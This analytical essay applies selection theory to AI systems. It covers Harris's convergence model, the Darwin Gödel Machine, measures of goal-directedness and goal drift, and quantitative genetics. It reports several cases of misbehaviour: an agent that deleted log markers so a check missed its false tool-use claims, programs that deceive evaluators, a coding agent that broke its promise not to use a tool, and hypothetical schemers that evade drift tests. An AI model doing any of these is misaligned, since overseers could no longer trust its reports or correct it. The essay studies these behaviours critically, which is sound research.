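Harris's main theorem uses a stronger condition called η-locking. At least a fraction η of every program's offspring must be locked copies, which have the same fitness as their parent and produce only more locked copies. Under this condition, if reachable fitness has an upper limit f*, mean fitness converges to f* and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

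The proof compares the growth rates of an elite and the rest of the population. Suppose f* is 2 and η is 0.1, and call the locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 the elite. All their descendants belong to the elite too. The rest of the population, not counting the offspring it sends into the elite, grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. A program with a fitness of 1.9 or less adds at most 1.9 offspring to the rest. An unlocked program with a higher fitness sends at least a tenth of its offspring into the elite, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

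Because reachable fitness comes as close to 2 as we like, some reachable program has a fitness above 1.9, say 1.95. Its locked copies multiply by 1.95 each generation and eventually outnumber the rest. If they start as a millionth of the population, they will make up half of it within 532 generations. The same argument works for any threshold between (1 − η)f* and f*, so almost all programs end up with a fitness as close to f* as we like.

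The theorem doesn't give a date for this because it doesn't specify when a program with a fitness of 1.95 will first appear. It also implies that locked copies take over, so almost every program eventually stops designing anything new. If the copies are exact, their goals stop changing too, whatever those goals are. An agent that wanted to preserve its goals might choose to make such copies, but the theorem requires every program to make them.

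Fitness in the model depends only on the program, so a locked copy keeps its fitness forever. But a real AI model can lose its users when their needs change or a rival offers something better. Harris lists other omissions, including communication and coalitions between AIs, and programs that change their designs in response to the current population. The tree also rules out merging two programs or borrowing code from another lineage. Boudry and Friederich expect such borrowing to be common, and give it as one reason the evolution of AI will be less typically Darwinian.

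If fitness has no upper limit, η-locking no longer ensures that nearly every program has high fitness. Suppose each new designer in a line gives 10% of its offspring to locked copies, 1% to a far fitter designer, and 89% to programs with zero fitness. If fitness rises fast enough along the line, the latest designer's offspring vastly outnumber all earlier programs. About 89% of the population then has zero fitness at any time, even though mean fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that under η-locking and unbounded fitness, the mean must keep reaching new highs. He doesn't know whether it can also keep falling back to low levels.

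### Fitness and human utility

Harris treats a program's utility to people as uncertain even when its fitness is known, and writes μ(f) for the expected utility of programs with fitness f. He takes the population's utility to be an average over its programs. If μ is continuous and bounded, and the conditions for convergence hold, expected utility converges to μ(f*).

This may be a bad outcome. If the fittest programs are the most addictive ones, μ might be 1 at a fitness of 1 and 0 at a fitness of 2. With f* equal to 2, the theorem then guarantees that expected utility falls to zero in the long run. Averaging can also hide a disaster, since a program that makes up a billionth of the population has little effect on a bounded average. Harris notes that letting utility fall without limit, for instance by making it the logarithm of fitness, can represent a catastrophe caused by a single program.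 But the theorem doesn't apply then, and convergence to a high fitness no longer guarantees a good result.

### Deception that pays

Harris also considers evaluators who can be fooled. He gives each program a capability and a deception strategy, and adds their contributions to get its fitness. He assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With η-locking and bounded fitness, the population's fitness converges to its highest value, which is the sum of the two contributions' separate maxima. Neither contribution can exceed its own maximum, so each must converge to it.

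For example, suppose capability contributes up to 1.5 to a program's fitness and deception up to 0.1. A fully capable and fully deceptive program has a fitness of 1.6, compared with 1.5 for an equally capable honest one. If both copy themselves, the ratio of honest to deceptive programs halves about every 11 generations. But if deceiving evaluators took effort that lowered the contribution from capability by 0.2, the honest program would be fitter and deception would decline.

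Harris's model bears on Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI must already be selfish in order to deceive its breeders. In the model, deception spreads because evaluators give more resources to programs that look better than they are, and no program has to want anything. But the fitness function never changes, so the evaluators never learn to detect the deception, whereas Boudry and Friederich expect that they would. If evaluators notice deception and penalise it by at least as much as it used to gain, its advantage disappears, but the model can't show whether that will happen.

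Harris tentatively suggests that people could reduce selection for deception by relying on automatic measures, such as performance on set tasks, instead of human judgement. In the example, the honest and the deceptive program would then both have a fitness of 1.5, and the odds between them would stay constant. Deceiving evaluators would no longer be an advantage, but existing deceptive programs would remain. If a fifth of the programs were deceptive when the new measure came in, selection would not change that share, though new designs still could.

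The proposal also gives up some of breeders' control, because people could no longer reject a program for a fault that the tasks fail to measure. Harris acknowledges that programs may exploit the scoring, which he calls reward hacking. If the skills needed for reward hacking also help a program deceive people, his assumption that deception evolves independently of capability is false, and selection by task scores could indirectly favour deception.

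### What stands in for a goal

The equations represent traits but not goals. A trait can be any set of programs, so the model could track the share of programs that pursue a given goal if someone could identify which programs pursue it.

Even with a perfect way to sort programs by goal, a goal would spread differently from a lineage. A program's lineage includes all of its descendants, and no other program can enter it, so the lineage's growth in each generation equals the mean fitness of its members. However, programs without a particular goal may design successors that have it, so growth in the number of programs with that goal also depends on what those other programs are and how they design.

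Suppose half the programs pursue X and have a fitness of 1, and all their successors pursue X too. The other half don't pursue X and have a fitness of 1.5, but a fifth of their successors do pursue it. If there are 100 programs of each kind, the next generation has 100 + 30 = 130 programs that pursue X and 120 that don't. The number pursuing X has grown by a factor of 1.3, although programs that pursue X have a fitness of only 1. Their share rises from 50% to 52%, reaches about 59% after ten generations, and approaches 60% in the long run.

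A goal can become common even if it lowers the fitness of the programs that have it, because fitter programs keep designing successors with that goal. Predicting whether a goal will spread therefore requires knowing both its effect on fitness and how often programs without it design successors that have it. Harris's theory doesn't supply that frequency.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a working system in which AI agents modify their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The new system tests changes instead of proving that they help. Each agent consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agents can rewrite the program but not the model's weights.

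The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from the archive. A separate language model reads the record of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement, and the parent changes its own code accordingly to produce a new agent. The new agent then takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it still has the basic ability to edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

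An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp[−10(α − 0.5)]) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the fraction of tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as for a childless agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks.

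Over one run, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | Best SWE-bench score | Best Polyglot score (subset of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
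| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Some of the improvements carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the SWE-bench run, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot beat the original by only about one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues tested it with two other models. Its changes may have suited the particular model it evolved with.

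In this system, as in Harris's model, AIs produce the variation and people set a selection rule that the AIs can't alter. But an agent's chance of reproducing falls as it has more children, whereas fitness in Harris's model never changes. The archive prevents the loss of good designs, much as locking does, and the version without an archive made little progress. But the archive doesn't satisfy η-locking, because stored agents don't multiply in proportion to their fitness, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

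The results also support the distinction between an agent's own fitness and the prospects of its lineage. Always choosing the best agent so far led to a lower final score, and the winning agent's lineage on SWE-bench included two agents that had scored worse than their parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that builds on this idea. It chooses parents by measuring how productive whole lines of descent are, so its criterion is closer to a lineage exponent than to an agent's own score.

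Zhang and colleagues measured the agents' coding ability and did not try to measure their goals. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but warned that if a test leaves out something people care about, repeated self-improvement could amplify misalignment.

They also report that an agent gamed its score in a separate experiment, where the system had to stop the language model from claiming to have used tools that it had not run. An automatic check detected these false claims using markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and scored well because the check could no longer find the fault. No human judged the results, so this is the kind of reward hacking that Harris expects to survive his proposal. But anyone who relied on the score would have believed that the agent had stopped making false claims, so an automatic test can still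 reward an agent for misleading people.

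## Measuring goals and goal drift in language-model agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine scored every agent on coding but not on its goals, so we can't tell from its records whether those goals changed over 80 rounds. Other researchers have tried to measure the goals of AI systems, mostly language-model agents. They have measured how well a candidate goal predicts behaviour, how consistently a model states its preferences, how closely an agent keeps to an instruction, and how far an agent's text moves from its first answer. If any of these measures could serve as the trait in a selection equation, that would weaken the sceptic's premise that AI goals have no agreed trait value.

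### Scoring behaviour against a candidate goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in saying that a system has goals when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula. An investigator supplies a utility function U, works out how a system pursuing U would behave, and measures how much better this predicts the real system's choices than random guessing does.

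A system may pursue a goal well or badly, so the method allows for every level of success. For each level, it uses the policy that achieves that much utility and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is a single decision, this policy takes action d in situation s with probability

πᵦ(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

where the sum runs over all available actions d′. If β is zero, every action is equally likely, and if β is large, the policy nearly always takes the best action. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the system's behaviour best:

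MEG = max over β of the average of [ln πᵦ(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the average is over the situations the system meets and the actions it takes. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best prediction sets β to ln 2, which gives the mouse an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. The average log-probability of its choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. Its MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

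A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. This matters if MEG is the trait in a selection equation. Suppose half the mice in a population always seek cheese, half always avoid it, and only the seekers reproduce. Average MEG stays at 0.69, so the selection term is zero, although the share of cheese-seekers has doubled. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. The average would then rise from 0 to 0.69.

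The result also depends on which goal the investigator tries. Consider a mouse that always moves right, wherever the cheese is:

| Trials with the cheese on the right | MEG for getting the cheese | MEG for going right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

An investigator who ran only the first kind of trial, and considered only cheese as the possible goal, would give the wrong goal the highest possible score. Testing the CoinRun agents only in their original training levels would have led to the same mistake.

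If the utility function is unknown, a computer can search a class of functions and report the highest MEG it finds. The researcher still has to choose which outcomes the functions may depend on. If they may depend on the system's own actions, any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score, because some function rewards exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would give little insight.

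The search can also find a narrower goal than the one an agent was built to pursue. In one experiment in a small grid world, the rewarded region grew from one square to as many as four. MEG for the true reward fell as the task became easier, since success gave less evidence of deliberate pursuit. But the MEG found by searching stayed high, because the agent went to the nearest rewarded squares and so appeared to be pursuing only those.

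Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) could serve as the trait in a selection model, because two observers will calculate the same value once the environment, the outcomes and the utility function are fixed. All the variants would have to face the same task, because the maximum MEG grows with the number of decisions, reaching about 69 for a hundred two-way choices. The investigator must also be able to run other policies in the environment, and the calculation may be intractable for large systems.

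### How fully a model uses its abilities

An agent may get a low score because it doesn't pursue the goal or because it lacks the ability to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

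GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose two models have to build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The first model measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm but builds only 17.1 cm. It gains 2.1 cm over the random average out of a possible 3 cm, so its score is 0.7. The second measures poorly and could reach only 16.5 cm, but it reaches that height, so its score is 1. The second model scores higher despite building a shorter tower because the score measures how fully a model uses its abilities.

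In the experiments, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Models could reduce the error by measuring a block several times. The researchers first had each model only estimate heights, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Other tasks required models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, in some cases while random actions and irrelevant text disrupted them. Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks.

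Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on the tasks that involved measuring, though the uncertainty was too large to be sure. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, then started building without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not eliminate the shortfall.

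The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks and in two separate tests, one counting how many measurements a model took and the other assessing how persistently it rebuilt a falling tower. This supports treating the score as a property of the model rather than of one task, but all the tasks took place in the same simulated world of blocks. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have given a model other goals, such as keeping its answers short, that conflict with careful measurement.

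*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also raises the concern that failure may reflect a lack of ability. The agent coped with task changes that left the difficulty the same, but irrelevant goal-like cues affected its behaviour. The study also uses probes, which read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasons.

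Everitt's score measures how hard a model tries to follow an instruction. It could serve as the trait in a selection equation, and developers who keep the models that finish assigned tasks may well be selecting for it. However, a model that stacks blocks because it wants to help and one that stacks them to win trust for some later purpose can both score 1. A rise in the average would show that models were trying harder at assigned tasks, but not what else they wanted.

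### Utility functions from stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models what they prefer instead of observing them perform tasks. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question presented two outcomes, and the model had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

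Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they fitted a utility function that allows for variation. Each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

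This kind of utility function fitted larger models better. Larger models were also more decisive. The probability that their preferences among three outcomes were circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% when choosing between each pair by coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They also report troubling preferences, including cases in which models valued AIs above people.

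A forced choice makes a model pick one of two outcomes even if it has no preference between them, but how well the formula fits the model's choices can partly reveal such gaps in its preferences. Thornley's agent with incomplete preferences prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. If the agent chooses B half the time when the alternative is A and half the time when it is A+, the formula must assign all three outcomes the same mean utility. The formula then predicts an even split between A+ and A, although the agent always chooses A+. The formula should therefore fit a model with many such gaps badly, so a good fit is some evidence that a model doesn't have many.

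This method measures how consistent a model's stated preferences are, and preferences can be consistent whatever the goal. But it also assigns a utility to each outcome, which is close to what the two raters were trying to estimate when they scored how much a system wants X. Using that utility as the trait makes models hard to compare, because each model's utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit.

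Suppose a modeller scales each model's utilities so that its worst listed outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Outcome X then scores 0.5 for model A and 0.6 for model B. If B's share of the population rises by 0.1, the selection term is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.01. The modeller then adds an outcome that has 1.5 times the utility of B's previous best outcome but falls within A's existing range. B's score for X falls to 0.4 and A's stays at 0.5, so the selection term becomes −0.01, although neither model has changed. Economists have the same difficulty when they compare the utilities of two people. The modeller could instead use the probability that a model chooses X over one fixed alternative, but the trait would then concern only that pair of outcomes.

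It is also unclear whether a model's one-letter answer about a hypothetical world predicts what it will do when it has tools and a task. Models do not always do what they say they will. In Apollo Research's tests for reward-seeking, a coding agent promised not to use a tool and then used it.

### Whether such measurements can be objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a network's internal states. Researchers who study behaviour have to look for objectives that nobody has specified, and those who examine a network's internals have trouble deciding where to draw a goal's boundaries. The paper proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

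MEG supports part of this argument, because the investigator chooses which goals to test, and the same mouse can score the maximum for one goal and zero for another. But anyone who calculates the score for a given goal in a given environment will get the same result. The objection is therefore stronger against claims to have found a system's one true goal than against measurements of its behaviour relative to a specified goal. Experiments on goal drift make the second kind of measurement, because they assign the goal at the start.

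### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave language models the role of portfolio manager at a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, gave each model the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the model received a budget and could buy and sell stocks. The profitable stocks had high emissions and the clean ones grew slowly, so the model couldn't serve both goals.

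In one experiment, the agent traded for 30 quarters under pressure to pursue a competing goal. If its task was to reduce emissions, it might read about rivals with higher returns or get an email from a pension fund that needed more income. None of these messages included an instruction to change its goal. Once it began to drift, it received news articles praising the new direction of the fund it traded for.

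In another experiment, the agent's temporary goal was to maximise profits until the fund's assets reached $5 billion. It then had to switch to reducing emissions for the last ten quarters. The agent had to check the fund's assets and notice for itself when to switch. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or about 90,000 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word).

The researchers calculated two scores. Drift through action is the drop in the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction applies only when the agent has previously had a temporary goal. It measures how much more of the final portfolio is in stocks the agent should have sold, compared with the run without pressure.

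| Model | Drift through action under pressure, with profit as the goal and a plain prompt | Drift after a temporary goal, with an explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | None through action in 240 runs, very little through inaction |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial after long profit phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost none through action without added pressure, but growing through inaction |
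| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial after 16 quarters, even without added pressure |

When the assigned goal was to reduce emissions, scores under pressure were lower, between 0.25 and 0.37. Explicitly prompting the agent to ignore the other goal removed most of the drift caused by pressure alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models that drifted most in one experiment and least in the other, so a drift score depends on the prompt and situation as well as the model.

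Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Agents drifted much less in nearly every case when the profit phase was replaced with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When the agent's earlier responses were replaced with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. They infer that agents tend to continue whatever pattern they see in their own record. They consider this evidence only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

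The scores have a technical flaw for use in a selection model, because random variation can look like drift. If an agent does better under pressure than in the comparison run, the researchers record a drift of zero before averaging the scores. For example, if half the runs are 0.1 above the comparison and half are 0.1 below, the average drift is zero, but the reported score is 0.05. The share of money invested in line with the assigned goal would be a better trait, because it can rise or fall.

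### Drift inherited from another agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They changed the score to depend on how the agent's money is invested at a given moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investments − misaligned investments) / total budget

An agent with 60% of its budget in aligned stocks, 20% in misaligned stocks and 20% uninvested has a drift score of 0.3. Unlike the original cumulative score, this score can return to zero if the agent corrects its course.

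Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and continued from its record for ten more quarters. The versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash that don't reason at length before acting inherited its drift and generally increased it. Models that reason first were more resistant, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

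Taking over from GPT-4o mini was harder after it had pursued a temporary goal. When it had spent 32 quarters on that goal and another ten failing to switch properly, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the other models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but left the old stocks in the portfolio.

This resembles transmission in the Price equation, except that the trait passes through a written record instead of a program or a network's weights. Suppose half of a company's agents have a drift of 0.8 and half have none. Managers give the drifting agents more successors because their results look better, so these successors make up 60% of the next generation. If each successor keeps half of the drift in the record it receives, the selection term is 0.1 × 0.8 = +0.08 and the transmission term is 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.24. Average drift falls from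 0.40 to 0.24, although selection favours drift.

Menon and colleagues did not measure such a transmission rule. In the experiment with pressure, all the successors continued from a single drifting run, so the results can't show how a successor's drift depends on the amount it receives. The experiment could be extended to test this, which would require records with several levels of drift, including none. It already shows that models differ greatly in how much drift they inherit.

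Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal fully until the prompt stated that the agent must use its whole budget, including money already invested in stocks. The more explicit prompt made little difference to most of the other models.

A simpler test gave the agent one goal in its system prompt and the opposite goal in a message from the user. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it had readily inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted ordinary pressure but usually followed the user here. Keeping to an instruction under pressure therefore seems to be a different trait from giving that instruction priority over another.

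Menon and colleagues also built a simulated hospital emergency room, where the agent must put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The pressure to drift comes from administrators' messages and from patient deaths, since a patient in critical condition has a 20% chance of dying at each step. Drift is the fraction of possible ordering mistakes that appear in the queue. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift here, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The score measures how far the agent departs from its instruction, so moving a dying uninsured patient ahead of an insured patient with a minor injury raises it, even though many people would prefer an agent that did this.

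### The Goal Drift Index

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of drift for systems that repeatedly improve themselves. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 189 tasks. In each cycle, the model answered a question, and feedback on the answer went into the prompt for the next attempt. They call the result an improved model, although this procedure revises answers and doesn't require changing the model's weights.

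Their Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the first one, using a weighted sum of four components:

| Component | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The meaning of the answers, as represented by the network's internal activity | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The overall spread of recent answers | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists and other formatting | 0.21 |
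| Lexical | How often each word or token appears | 0.12 |

Suppose a model first gives a one-line answer to a maths problem and later adds several lines of working. The meaning has changed little, so the semantic component is 0.1. The structural component is 1, its maximum, because every feature it counts has at least doubled. If the other two components are 0.5 each, the index is the weighted sum 0.038 + 0.145 + 0.21 + 0.06, or about 0.45.

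That would count as excessive drift, since the threshold was 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and threshold by having people label answers from a few early cycles as drifting or not. They chose the weights that best separated the two groups, and the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. They report six calibration tasks in one passage and 18 in another. They also describe the thresholds as specific to each kind of task, but report 0.44 for all three.

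| Kind of task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Answering truthfully | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications. The average index stayed below the threshold for each kind of task, but a run was supposed to stop once it exceeded the threshold, which would itself help keep the averages low. The researchers don't report the same cycles without their safeguards, so we can't tell how much drift the safeguards prevented. The paper gives the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as 27.5% in some places and about 91% in others.

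The index measures change in the text a model produces, and its connection to goals depends on the labels people gave during calibration. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by only one word, but that difference could matter more than several lines of extra working. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index may miss misalignment already present in the first answers.

The index gives each system a number, so it could be used in a selection equation, but it measures only how far a system has moved, not in which direction. Two lines of systems could both be 0.33 from their common starting point, one because its answers had become more honest and the other because its answers had become more deceptive. The average index would then stay at 0.33 whichever line grew.

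### Whether these measurements are about goals

One reason to use such proxies is that they measure what operators need to know. Operators usually give language-model agents goals through written instructions, so whether an agent keeps following those instructions is an important fact about how it pursues goals. An operator can directly measure whether a trading agent still follows its mandate after 60 quarters, without deciding whether the agent really wants anything.

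Some of the measurements also support one another. Arike and colleagues asked their agents to state their goals at the end of each run, and agents with higher drift scores were generally more likely to state a goal different from the assigned one. Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked similarly across several tasks. These agreements would be surprising if the scores were arbitrary. A selection equation needs only a defined trait for each variant. The share of money an agent invests as instructed is such a trait, as well defined as whether the agent asks before deleting a file.

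A sceptic can reply that claims about what training "selects for" concern goals a system has acquired for itself. Arike and colleagues say their experiments cover only goals given in a prompt. A schemer that followed every instruction in order to be deployed would score zero for drift and get full marks for using its abilities. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. If developers selected models for low drift, the average score could improve while the share of schemers stayed the same or grew.

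Both sides could be right about different claims. The measurements can support a selection model of how faithfully agents follow instructions, but extending it to acquired goals requires evidence that the two are connected. Researchers could look for that evidence by building on the trading experiment, where agents under pressure drifted further from profit towards low emissions than the reverse. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models preferred low emissions or the messages in favour of them were more persuasive. Researchers could first use forced choices to measure each model's preference between the two outcomes, then expose all the models to the same messages. If the stated preferences predicted the direction and size of each model's drift, that would be evidence that both methods were measuring something the model already had before the task.

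## What a developed selection theory would have to supply

A selection model still lacks a good score for an AI's goals, and it would need more than that to forecast how those goals change. Two other fields have selection theories that already produce numbers: quantitative genetics, which studies how measurable traits pass from parents to offspring, and the psychology of learning.

### The breeder's equation

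Animal and plant breeders forecast the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus the population average. The response R is the average of their offspring minus the same population average. The heritability h² is the fraction of the trait's variance that comes from additive genetic differences, meaning the separate effects of genes added together. If h² is 0.4 and the parents average 5 units above the population, their offspring will average 0.4 × 5 = 2 units above it. In the Price equation, the selection term is then +5 and the transmission term is −3, so heritability supplies the transmission rule that the Price equation does not specify.

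*The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) explains how the breeder's equation, R = h²S, follows from Price's covariance. Let the trait z be the sum of a genetic part a and an independent part e that offspring don't inherit. Suppose relative fitness rises by β for each unit of z, and nothing else links fitness to the trait. The covariance between fitness and the trait is then β Var(z), which is the selection differential S. The covariance between fitness and the genetic part is β Var(a), which is the response to selection R. Dividing the second by the first gives R/S = Var(a)/Var(z) = h².

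The assumption that nothing else links the trait to fitness often fails in the wild. Hajduk and colleagues studied 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, an Australian songbird. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first four weeks out of the nest, and about 17% of the variance in weight was genetic. The breeder's equation therefore predicts that fairy-wrens will get heavier, but they haven't. The slope relating survival to weight was 0.108 for the birds' actual weights and −0.025 for the genetic component of weight, although the second estimate was very uncertain. Hatching at a good time probably made nestlings both heavier and more likely to survive, so weight itself may not have improved their survival.

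The forecast failed for another reason in red deer on the Scottish island of Rum. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2019) reports that females that gave birth earlier in the year had more offspring over their lives. With a heritability of 0.17, the breeder's equation predicted that births would move 1.45 days earlier over 45 years, but they moved 12.3 days earlier. Family records suggested a genetic change of about 2.1 days, close to the prediction. Much of the remaining shift came from warmer weather and other non-genetic causes, so the equation may have predicted the effect of selection correctly even though it predicted birth dates poorly.

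Heritability has to be measured again for each new case because, as *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* stresses, it describes one trait in one population at one time. The breeder's equation also relies on the parents' genetic values having a bell-shaped distribution, which nobody can observe, as Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*. A population of AI models with two distinct goals and nothing in between would not have such a distribution.

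### Selection within one animal's behaviour

Matthias Borgstede and Frank Eggert's 2021 multilevel model of behavioural selection applies the Price equation to learning. The population is a set of occasions on which one animal meets the same situation, such as the trials of an experiment. The trait b is the amount of some behaviour on each occasion, such as the number of pecks.

A pigeon doesn't reproduce between pecks, so the model replaces fitness with a fitness predictor p, an event that statistically predicts survival and reproduction. Food is a positive predictor and physical threat a negative one. The change in average behaviour is

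Δb = β Cov(b, p) + δ

where β is the amount by which fitness rises with each unit of the predictor, and δ is any change that doesn't come from selection.

Borgstede and Anselme (2024), in *Model-based estimates for operant selection*, estimated these terms for nine pigeons looking for food on a board that had a grain in every hole of one half and none in the other. A pigeon's rate of food capture is the share of its time it spends in the food half, times its pecking speed there, times the fraction of pecks that succeed. For each of these behaviours, they estimated the day 4 value that would have yielded only as much food as on day 1, and attributed the difference between that and the actual day 4 value to selection.

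One pigeon, for example, captured food at a rate of 0.02 on day 1 and 0.08 on day 4. With its day 4 speed of 0.80 and success rate of 0.13, it could have captured food at the day 1 rate by spending only 0.02/(0.80 × 0.13), or 19%, of its time in the food half. It actually spent 76% of its time there, so the estimated effect of selection is +0.57. But it had spent 83% of its time there on day 1, so δ in the model must be −0.64 to account for the fall.

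| Average for nine pigeons | Day 1 | Day 4 | Change attributed to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in the food half | 0.80 | 0.76 | +0.38 |
| Pecking speed | 0.53 | 0.71 | +0.38 |
| Successful pecks | 0.07 | 0.13 | +0.06 |

These estimates are weaker evidence than they look. The calculation gives a positive estimate for all three behaviours whenever a pigeon captures food faster than before, and all nine pigeons did. Even the pigeon whose success rate fell from 0.20 to 0.14 has a positive estimate for selection on success. Borgstede and Anselme say that each estimate assumes selection acted on that behaviour alone. Their method also divides up a change that has already happened, rather than forecasting one as the breeder's equation does.

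### Whether psychologists need "response strength"

Psychologists traditionally say that a reward strengthens the response before it. In 2020, Simon and colleagues argued in *On the “Strength” of Behavior* that the concept of response strength is unnecessary. Nobody observes strength directly, and researchers infer it from how often, how quickly or how persistently an animal responds, so using strength to explain those facts is circular. The word adds nothing if it only means the probability of a response.

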